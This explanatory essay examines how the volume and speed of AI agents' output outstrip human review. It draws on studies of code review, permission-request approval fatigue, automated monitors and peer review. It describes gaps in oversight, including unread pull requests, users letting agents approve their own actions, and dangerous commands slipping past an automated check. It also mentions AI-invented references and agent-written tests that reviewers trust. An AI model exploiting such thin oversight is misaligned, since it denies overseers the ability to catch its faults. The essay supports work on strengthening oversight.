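# When AI produces more than people can review: volume, speed and the limits of checking a sample

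## What does it mean for AI output to outrun human review?

In human review of AI, a person examines what an AI system has produced and decides whether to accept it. The person might read code before customers use it, check a legal filing before it goes to court, or go through a log of what a system did overnight. AI output outruns review when there is too much of it, or it takes effect too quickly, for the people responsible to examine it properly. This can happen even if the system is no more intelligent than they are.

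An *assessor* is any person or body that has to judge whether an AI system or its output is safe or correct, such as an engineer who approves a change to a program, an outside auditor or a regulator. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, such as running code or sending messages. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its Claude models in its own work, describes how recent agents are. A few years ago people asked a chatbot for a snippet of code and copied the answer into a text editor. Agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. When people copied the code themselves, they handled every piece at least once, but with agents nobody has to.

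A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, and other industries have since followed, including carmakers and healthcare. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a yearly chance below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence, such as test results or reports from outsiders who tried to break the system, supports the arguments. The scope states the conditions under which all this holds. The developer usually writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a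 regulator acts on it. Throughout, the system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing.

Much of that evidence depends on someone having looked. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a widely available model whose safeguards include an AI assistant that watches for misuse and flags suspicious activity to a member of staff. This works only if the member of staff has time to review the flags. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI rely too much on the developer's failure to find problems at release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights succeeded. Their criticism is stronger when there is a lot of output, because failing to find problems is weak evidence unless the search was thorough. Legislation also relies on human review. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper about patent offices, courts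 and journals facing a flood of AI-assisted submissions, Naito (2026) notes that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems and is written on the assumption that they will have the capacity to do so.

Reviewers probably rely on reading because they don't have to know in advance what might be wrong. An automatic test catches the faults that somebody thought to test for. An engineer who reads the code can also notice that it solves the wrong problem or sends customer data somewhere it shouldn't.

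### Quantity, speed and quality

Suppose a software company has AI agents that write code all day. Each piece of work arrives as a *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared body of code that a colleague normally reviews before it is added. A typical pull request is 200 lines long and contains nothing unusual. An ordinary engineer could judge in forty minutes whether it is sound.

Suppose the agents submit 200 of these changes a day and the company has five people to review them. Most changes go unread or get only a glance. This is a *quantity gap*, where reviewers could judge any single item given time, but the system produces more than they can review.

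A *speed gap* can arise from a single pull request. Suppose an agent with permission to change the live payment system directly introduces an error at noon. An engineer who starts reviewing the change immediately finishes at 12:40, when customers have been paying the wrong amounts for forty minutes. The company had enough reviewers and the change was easy to understand, but it took effect before the review could finish. The term also covers slower cases where the system changes during the assessment, such as when a developer replaces a model two months into a three-month audit.

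The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this gap long before AI agents existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can surpass people at a task without surpassing human intelligence. Because machines act faster than people can understand what they are doing, he wrote, human criticism may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". One of his examples is a bottle factory with a program that maximises production. The program can bankrupt the owner with unsaleable stock before the owner learns that it should have stopped six months earlier, even though any of the bottles would have been easy to inspect.

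*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that fallbacks for undoing damage afterwards, such as emergency switches and rollbacks, may fail where agents take consequential and irreversible actions. For example, the company can restore last week's code but can't recall an email.

A *quality gap* exists when assessors could not judge the output correctly even with ample time. For example, an agent might submit a single change, a new encryption routine based on mathematics that nobody at the company can follow. The company's engineers could not tell a sound version from a broken one, however long they had to review it.

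Writers on the subject often treat quantity and speed as one problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses the single name "oversight saturation" for agents that act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can keep up with. But the two problems need different solutions. More reviewers will close a quantity gap, but they won't help with a payment system that changed at noon. There the company needs a delay before changes take effect, and someone to review the changes during that delay. Neither extra staff nor extra time helps with the encryption routine, unless the new staff are better at mathematics than the current reviewers.

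Most research on supervising advanced AI has had the encryption routine in mind. The field's name for the problem is *scalable oversight*, which one common definition describes as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that this gets the order of events wrong. Volume, they think, is in danger of overwhelming human oversight long before AI output passes beyond what experts can understand, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of output. Some of their support is testimony from inside the laboratories: they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more. Remarks like that show that people have stopped reading. They don't show that the same people would have understood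 everything if they had kept going, so the order of events remains a judgement, if a plausible one. Nor do the gaps have to arrive one at a time. (Whether a large enough quantity gap amounts in practice to a quality gap is a harder matter.)

### The arithmetic of a review queue

Naito writes the limit on review as an inequality. Let V be the number of items that need review in a given period, L the reviewer time that one item takes at the depth the institution requires, and C the reviewer time available in the period. Substantive review is possible only if

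V × L ≤ C

When V × L exceeds C, the *coverage ratio* C/(VL) falls below one, and reviewers either leave some items unread or read each item less thoroughly.

The software company's agents write 40,000 lines a day, in 200 pull requests of 200 lines each. A reviewer can read 300 lines an hour for up to four hours a day, which comes to 1,200 lines. Dividing 40,000 by 1,200 gives 33.3, so the company needs 34 reviewers to read it all.

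The figure of 300 lines an hour is at the cautious end of the range recommended in a study of code review at Cisco. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* covers 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines in the mid-2000s and recommends staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes at a stretch. These numbers are a rough guide, because the maker of the reviewing software produced the analysis and the code dates from long before AI agents. At 500 lines an hour, the requirement falls to 20 reviewers. Four hours of review a day is already a generous assumption if each sitting should end after 90 minutes.

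The company has five. In time, V × L is 200 pull requests at 40 minutes each, or about 133 hours a day, and C is 20 hours. The coverage ratio is 0.15. What the five people do about it is up to them or their manager:

| Reading pace (lines an hour) | Time per line | Lines read per day by five reviewers | Share of output read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12 seconds | 6,000 | 15% |
| 500 | 7.2 seconds | 10,000 | 25% |
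| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 20,000 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 1.8 seconds | 40,000 | 100% |

In the first row of the table, 34,000 lines a day go into the product unseen. In the last row, reviewers go over every line, but at twice the pace above which AgileConnection thinks a reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. A manager who counts approvals would see full coverage in that row. The coverage ratio is still 0.15 in all four rows, because L is the time an item needs, not the time it gets.

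That makes L the easiest term in the inequality to lower. An institution that never wrote down what depth of review it requires can satisfy V × L ≤ C on any day by counting less and less thorough checks as reviews until the queue clears. L also includes more than reading. Naito counts three parts: identifying the kind of statement, judging it by the right standard, and responding, which for code means explaining the fault and checking the corrected version. On that count, 34 reviewers is a low estimate.

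A real organisation can fit more than one row at once. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company where the load per reviewer doubled. People there reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests, and more of the reviews they wrote were approvals without a comment.

Overload can also make the agents appear to improve when they haven't. Suppose the *defect rate*, the share of pull requests that a careful review would reject, is 5 per cent, and a careful reviewer notices the defect in 60 per cent of the bad ones. (Both numbers are invented.) Ten of the day's 200 pull requests are then defective. With 34 reviewers, the company catches six and misses four. With five careful reviewers, who reach only 30 pull requests, it catches about one and misses nine. Naito makes the general point that an institution observes, and learns from, only the errors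 it detects. In this example, recorded defects fall from six a day to about one, although the agents still produce ten.

On the same numbers, skimming everything would catch more defects than carefully reading a small part, provided the skimmer noticed more than 9 per cent of the defects. A skimmer may or may not manage that at 1.8 seconds a line. Carefully reading a randomly chosen part can at least begin to provide a trustworthy estimate of how many defects remain, which skimming cannot.

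Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The division is not in doubt, but how large C is for a given body of reviewers, and how quickly their judgement worsens beyond it, have not been measured. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions that cut examiners' hours per application led them to search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity. The paper is also about institutions that must accept whatever the public sends them. A company that runs its own agents can reduce V, though it would lose some of the benefit it bought them for. The effect of load continuing to grow faster than capacity requires a separate calculation.

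### Bainbridge's operator

The worry is older than language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and flight decks where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator stayed on to watch. Designers tended to see the operator as unreliable and automated whatever they could. That left the operator to do the tasks nobody had worked out how to automate, monitor the machine, and take over when it failed. But people who no longer run a plant lose the skill of running it, and taking over is likely to demand more skill than usual. Bainbridge also drew on experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without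 noticing what they are". A reviewer can likewise approve a long pull request without noticing what is in it.

Bainbridge argued that where decisions can be fully specified, a computer makes them faster than the operator, using more factors and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's opinion should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". If a person must monitor the details, she argued, the computer has to decide by methods, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient.

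*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to today's agents: the more capable the system, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. The comparison is imperfect because Bainbridge's operator had too little to look at, while someone with 200 pull requests waiting has too much. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet dial is therefore weak evidence about reading code, but the point about real-time checking still applies. Bainbridge's stopgap was to have an automatic alarm do the watching that people cannot, but with agents too, someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

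## How far has AI output already outgrown review?

The most detailed measurements come from a single company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. He and colleagues obtained the firm's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The firm reached its target in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

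The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The average developer opened about twice as many pull requests a month as before and changed 2.4 times as many lines.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent, passing the human share soon after the announcement. People also commented on a smaller share of all pull requests, down from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, while approvals without comment doubled.

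A reviewer who approves a simple change without comment may still have read it carefully, and the records don't show how long anyone looked. But if reviewers had been reading every pull request as closely as before, we would expect twice the load to produce more than three critical comments a month. It seems they had a roughly fixed amount of attention and were already using all of it.

Delays peaked in 2025, when one pull request in ten took 66 hours or more from the first saved change to the end of review. That figure fell in 2026 only because more changes skipped the slow review queue, so the drop did not mean that reviewers had caught up. Among merged pull requests on which a person commented, the slowest tenth still took at least about 73 hours, up from 63 before the surge.

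He and colleagues can say with some confidence that AI raised output, because they compare each developer before and after adopting the tools. They compare some measures of review in the same way, and find that bare approvals grew faster than commented reviews after adoption. Their evidence that people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests is only the trend at one company. Part of that fall was also deliberate, because late in the period the company began letting automated tools approve some changes. The company was enthusiastic about AI and didn't cap what its engineers could spend on it, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

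### How much more code there is

Other organisations have also measured growth, though the amounts differ widely. Anthropic has published figures for its own engineers. Houck (2026) reports some of Meta's figures in *What are code reviews even for?*, a newsletter article from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity. Bodkin and colleagues analysed the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI, covering one quarter in early 2024, before coding agents were common, and three recent quarters.

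The broadest study is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). It uses records from Jellyfish, an analytics company whose customers track their engineering teams' work, to compare firms before and after adopting AI agents, relative to firms that had not adopted them at the time. Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November 2026 with data up to August. The new version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, according to the summary in Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

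| Whose code | What grew | Growth | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's engineers | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times | 2024 |
| Meta's developers | Changes per developer; lines per change that a person merged | 1.5 times; 2.1 times | A year earlier |
| Regular contributors to open-source AI projects | Code submitted per person (median) | 2.8 times | Early 2024 |
| The company that He and colleagues followed | Lines per developer per month | 2.4 times | Early 2025 |
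| Chen and Stratton's 655 firms | Lines of code | 1.4 times | What they would have written without agents |

The last row is the lowest partly because Chen and Stratton try to isolate what agents added, while the other rows include all growth, whatever caused it. Their figure is also an average over everyone at a firm, including people who never used the tools. Isolating AI's effect lowers the figure for the single company too. Raw output per developer doubled there, but the estimated effect of AI falls to about 1.5 times once He and colleagues allow for changes that affected all the developers in a given month. Economists are more interested in the smaller number, but reviewers have to deal with all the growth.

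Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic warns that its eightfold rise in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity over quality. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic suspects that even this was somewhat high. But reviewers need time to read padded code too. If an engineer spent half an hour a day in 2024 reading colleagues' changes, reading the same share at the same pace would now take four hours a day.

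People outside Anthropic don't know how much of this output its staff still read. Anthropic reports that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Bodkin and colleagues note that no leading AI lab publishes figures on how well its staff understand what the agents write.

### Longer queues or less reading

A firm with more code than its reviewers can handle may let changes wait, or it may read less. The company with the doubling target let some changes wait, then read much less. Chen and Stratton's firms seem to have mostly let changes wait. After they adopted agents, pull requests rose by 35.7 per cent and the time from submission to approval by 56.1 per cent. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, and reviews took longer. Reviewers also left 38.6 per cent more comments on each change. Some of those comments may come from AI review tools, which 79.1 per cent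 of the firms had adopted, but people still wrote most of them.

These firms also moved people into reviewing. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4 per cent while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 per cent. Review labour therefore grew about as fast as lines of code, but the queue still got longer. This may be because each change took more work to get through. The August version of the paper reports that a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents. In Naito's inequality, both V and L rose.

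Hiring would not quickly fix this, because new employees don't know the code. According to Woodruff's summary, people who already knew the code in question did 82.8 per cent of the reviews.

Woodruff had argued earlier the same week that most overloaded teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. The withdrawal seems right for the firms studied, but less clearly so for firms in general, because, as Woodruff says, companies that pay to have their engineering measured are probably more disciplined than most. The paper's findings also changed between versions. In August, with 718 firms and data up to March, Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in finished work (tickets that engineers close once the code is live) and ruled out a rise of more than 12 per cent. In November they estimated a rise of 13.7 per cent, of borderline significance, which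 is still far less than the growth in code but above the maximum they gave in August.

Houck reports that the share of changes at Meta reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and that reviewers in some large groups face thousands of pending changes. Houck gives no percentages for the delay, so we can't tell how serious it is. In response, Meta built a system that scores changes by risk and approves some of the safer ones without human review.

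In open-source AI projects, the share of pull requests that people review has barely changed for most contributors. Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappears if each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Rates were lowest for 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of such accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and fewer than 30 per cent in recent quarters, or about 40 per cent counting only projects active throughout.

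Comments per thousand lines fell much more sharply. By June 2026 they had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46 per cent for the rest. If reviewers had written the same number of comments while the code grew 2.8 times, the rate would have fallen to about 35 per cent. The comparison is rough because the growth figure covers regular contributors, while the comment rate covers nearly everyone. But a steady number of comments would fit the pattern at the single company, where reviewers kept commenting on three pull requests a month however many arrived.

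This measure is imperfect because AI-written code may be wordier, and reviewers have little to say about a long file of routine tests. Bodkin and colleagues also have only one early quarter for comparison, so they can't show whether the decline had begun before agents arrived. They count AI use from traces that contributors leave behind, and found it in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the study period. They treat that figure as a minimum, so some of the pull requests counted as human surely involved AI.

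AI output may not have caused the thinner review. The best reason for doubt comes from *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026), which followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents started contributing. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. The only large difference associated with agents was in pull request descriptions, which became 76.8 per cent longer. Agents were also associated with slightly more testing by developers.

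Reviewers everywhere may have been getting more lenient for other reasons, or the comparison group may have been using AI in ways that leave no trace in a repository, such as pasting in code from a chat window. Awan's result doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does mean that a before-and-after comparison without a control group can't establish how much of a decline in review is due to volume. The falling share of pull requests that people reviewed, reported by He and colleagues, and the falling rate of comments, reported by Bodkin and colleagues, both come from comparisons of this kind.

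### Papers and patents

Outside software, the available figures mostly cover how much material is submitted, with little on how closely anyone reads it. Naito cites an analysis of more than two million preprints (papers posted publicly before peer review), which found that authors who started using language models increased their output by 23.7 to 89.3 per cent, depending on their field and background. Some of the pressure on reviewers predates AI, because the number of published articles was already growing faster than the number of active researchers. But by 2025 the computer-science section of arXiv, the field's main preprint server, had stopped accepting survey articles and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review, citing a surge of submissions.

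Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, according to Naito. No patent office can train examiners fast enough to match that increase. But one month doesn't establish a trend, and the link to AI-assisted drafting comes from the trade press. The number of applications is also a poor measure of the work involved. Naito points out that an application with three claims and a ten-page description is a very different task from one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references.

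Peer review is shifting to AI, much as review did at the software company. An estimated 21 per cent of the reviews submitted to the 2026 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. The company had adopted AI reviewers openly and could count what they did, but a conference organiser who receives a review under a person's name may not know that the person never read the paper.

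### Has less review led to more harm?

So far, the outcome data from software show no sudden collapse in quality. At the company that He and colleagues followed, the share of pull requests that engineers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, but this is weak evidence about quality because the standard for merging had also changed. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, is a better measure, and it declined slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week, authors were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

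Other figures from the company are less comforting. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. Without access to the company's bug tracker, He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Failures can also increase while the failure rate falls, if output grows enough. Reverts per developer, for example, rose about 1.4 times although their share of pull requests fell slightly. Naito argues that where errors can do severe harm, their absolute number matters more than their rate.

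Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents, though the estimate was slightly negative. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching bad code and sending it back, which would explain why so much more code leads to only a little more finished software. This is plausible, but the paper has no data on outages. One of the 21 engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written changes, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all AI-written code.

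Meta's results look the best of all, but its automated system picks changes that it scores as low-risk, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. The system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. Engineers reverted the merged changes about a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents about one-fiftieth as often. Meta seems able to identify safe changes, but these results don't show whether a human reviewer would have done better or worse on them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) warns that the balance between benefits and drawbacks may shift as the system takes on more.

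Reverts, bug reports and incidents only capture problems that someone notices, usually within weeks. Customers will report a broken checkout page within the hour. These figures miss security holes that nobody has exploited yet and code that works today but that no one will be able to modify in two years. Research on this slower damage is mixed. In a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. But their own earlier study of open-source projects found a lasting trade-off between speed and quality.

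The clearest case of defects getting past reviewers comes from academic publishing. Naito reports that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two major computer-science conferences, contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up. Any reviewer could have caught these by searching for the titles, but reviewers seldom checked every reference even before AI. A paper with invented references may still have sound results.

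## How well do people review when there is too much to read?

A reviewer who spent about a minute looking up each reference in a paper would catch nearly all the invented ones, but a reviewer with six papers due on Friday will catch very few. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that a reviewer who examines a defective item notices the defect. It depends on the reviewer, how fast they have to work, how long they have been reading and how often they find a defect.

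In the example of the software company, careful reviewers noticed 60 per cent of defects, which is generous for someone working alone. Panko (2007) collected the evidence on code inspection in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, because he wanted companies to inspect spreadsheets the same way. In laboratory experiments, people usually catch 40 per cent of the defects or fewer. In one experiment, individuals caught 23 per cent of the planted errors and teams of three caught 44 per cent.

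### Reading speed

Panko also reports a 1991 study in which inspectors who read 150 lines an hour found faults in 3.7 per cent of the lines, while those who read 750 lines an hour found faults in 0.8 per cent. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets in financial reporting, cites a similar drop, from 1.6 to 0.6 per cent, as reading speed rose from 50 to 200 lines an hour.

Multiplying these figures shows that in the 1991 study the slow inspectors found between five and six faults an hour, and the fast ones found six, despite getting through five times as much code. The Cisco study fits this too, since AgileConnection advises managers to expect about 15 defects an hour, and more only when the reviewer has fewer than 150 lines to look at. Reviewers seem to find about the same number of faults an hour however fast they read. If so, a manager who tells them to hurry will get many more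 lines approved but about the same number of faults found.

Slower reviews may find more faults partly because faults slow inspectors down, since they have to stop and write up each one. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, addressed part of this problem by allowing for differences in the developers' ability. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, and found that review speed still mattered. At 200 lines an hour or less, individual reviewers found more than half of the defects in the code.

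### Attention over a long review

Reviewers also tire within a single review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change of five short files, with one bug in the first file and an unrelated bug in the last. They swapped the two files for about half the developers. One bug was in a function that should have given a discount to customers at membership levels two to four but left out level two. The odds of finding it were 64 per cent lower when its file came last, so if half the developers caught it in the first file, about a quarter would catch it in the last. Position made no difference for the other bug, a missing `break` statement that doubled some shipping costs. Perhaps experienced Java programmers recognise a missing `break` on sight but had to compare the code with its documentation to find the discount bug.

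*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and found that with each additional file, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7 per cent. At that rate, ten more files would lower the odds by about 60 per cent. A file's position had a much smaller effect on bugs. Developers later had to fix bugs in 56.7 per cent of the files listed first and 61.5 per cent of those listed thirtieth.

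Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, probably because difficult files attract both comments and bugs. This makes comments a poor measure of d. The falling comment rates that He and colleagues and Bodkin and colleagues recorded suggest that reviewers paid less attention, but they don't show how many more bugs got through.

Bainbridge's half-hour limit came from research on vigilance, in which people watch for brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Code does too, so a reviewer won't miss a bug by looking away for a moment, but can still miss it if their mind wanders. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either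 10 or 50 per cent of displays, and concluded that mind wandering explained most of the missed rare targets.

### Rare defects

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In an example from one of Wolfe's talks, reported by the Boston radio station WBUR (2011), a typical checker misses about four of 20 bags containing weapons in a pile of 40, but eight or nine when the same 20 are in a pile of 1,000.

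Experts doing their real jobs also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread these over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1 per cent of what the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Later six of them read all 100 images in one sitting and missed 12 per cent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers. The settings also differed in that the six readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them, but this should have made them less careful, if anything.

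When targets are rare, searchers tend to give up on each image sooner and to want more evidence before they call something a target. Naito expects the same of people who review AI output: as the AI makes fewer errors, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of those that remain. But the experiments used images, and the searchers knew roughly what a tumour or a gun looks like. Faults in code have no fixed appearance, and it isn't clear whether that makes the effect weaker or stronger.

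### Deferring to the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests without checking it. Panko describes an experiment in which students wrote with or without a grammar checker. Those who had the checker made more grammatical errors because they often accepted its wrong suggestions.

An agent's pull request often comes with a fluent description and passing tests that the agent may have written itself. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers who found an agent's code hard to review sometimes took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct.

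Making reviewers more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. Naito cites experiments in which people rated text as less accurate when it was labelled as AI-written, whether or not it was true. Reviewers who distrust everything will catch more defects, but they will also send back more sound work, which uses up time they were already short of. Showing people an explanation of the AI's output has also often failed to reduce automation bias.

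### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, asks its user by default before running a command or changing a file, and a long session can involve dozens or hundreds of these requests. People who answer that many tend to stop reading them, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on this with 1,053 paid testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on projects of their own. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it ran nothing dangerous.)

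Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, in which a model screens each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode let through. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent among those who had already answered 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

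Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had little at stake. A dangerous command could only wreck a test environment, so testers who kept that in mind might have approved one even when they weren't tired. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like fatigue, but testers were already missing five out of six dangerous commands before they had much time to tire. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so the experiment can't show how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. The programmer Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, found approval fatigue entirely believable, but pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got past the automated check.

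In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show poor review. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude shows them before starting a task, which suggests more strongly that they review individual requests less carefully. Plans may deserve more objections, but a plan is also a single thing to read, and the user can see why it matters. A quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission requests switched off.

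Some requests don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review had played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` is approving whatever the script contains.

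Approvals are therefore a bad guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be doing so out of habit or to get on with their work, so a tool shouldn't take those clicks as a reason to start granting the same permission automatically. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have worked out that their attention is more useful elsewhere. The experiment also measured how people typically click, so it provides little evidence of what careful review can do. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that handing review to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who really does check every command.

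### When institutions cut the time per item

The best evidence from outside the laboratory is Frakes and Wasserman's research on American patent examiners. Naito relies on it for the finding that examiners grant weaker patents when they have fewer hours per application. Those examiners had just been promoted, so their added experience should have improved their work, which makes lack of time a more convincing explanation for the weaker patents.

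The errors also went in one direction. To refuse a patent, an examiner generally has to find earlier work that rules it out, so an unfinished search tends to end in a grant. In health insurance, the default can be rejection. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at an American insurer were spending about a second on each claim they rejected. Nobody can read a medical file in a second, so the doctors can't have based those rejections on reading the files. In both cases the shortage of time favoured whichever decision took the least work, which for a pull request is usually approval.

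### How missed errors add up

Naito combines volume, error and attention in a short formula. If V is the number of items in a period and p is the defect rate, then

undetected errors = V × p × (1 − d)

The errors that the institution does notice number V × p × d. The table applies this to the software company, starting from the day when it had 34 careful reviewers. Its output then triples, the agents halve their defect rate, and the reviewers, who have no new colleagues, become half as likely to notice a defect. (These numbers are invented, though the company that He and colleagues followed did see its pull requests triple.)

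| What has changed | Items a day (V) | Defect rate (p) | Detection probability (d) | Defects caught | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 5% | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Output triples | 600 | 5% | 60% | 18 | 12 |
| Agents also improve | 600 | 2.5% | 60% | 9 | 6 |
| Reviewers also notice less | 600 | 2.5% | 30% | 4.5 | 10.5 |

In the last row, the agents' defect rate is half what it was at the start and the log contains fewer defects, but the company misses more than twice as many. If its reviewers' attention were not restored, the company would need agents with a defect rate below 1 per cent to get back to four missed defects a day.

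Rising volume can do more damage than inattention. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors (d), inattention can at worst multiply the missed errors by two and a half, because reviewers would then miss every error. Volume (V) has no such limit. Where d is as low as it was among Anthropic's testers, removing the human check would increase the number of dangerous commands that get through by only about 16 per cent.

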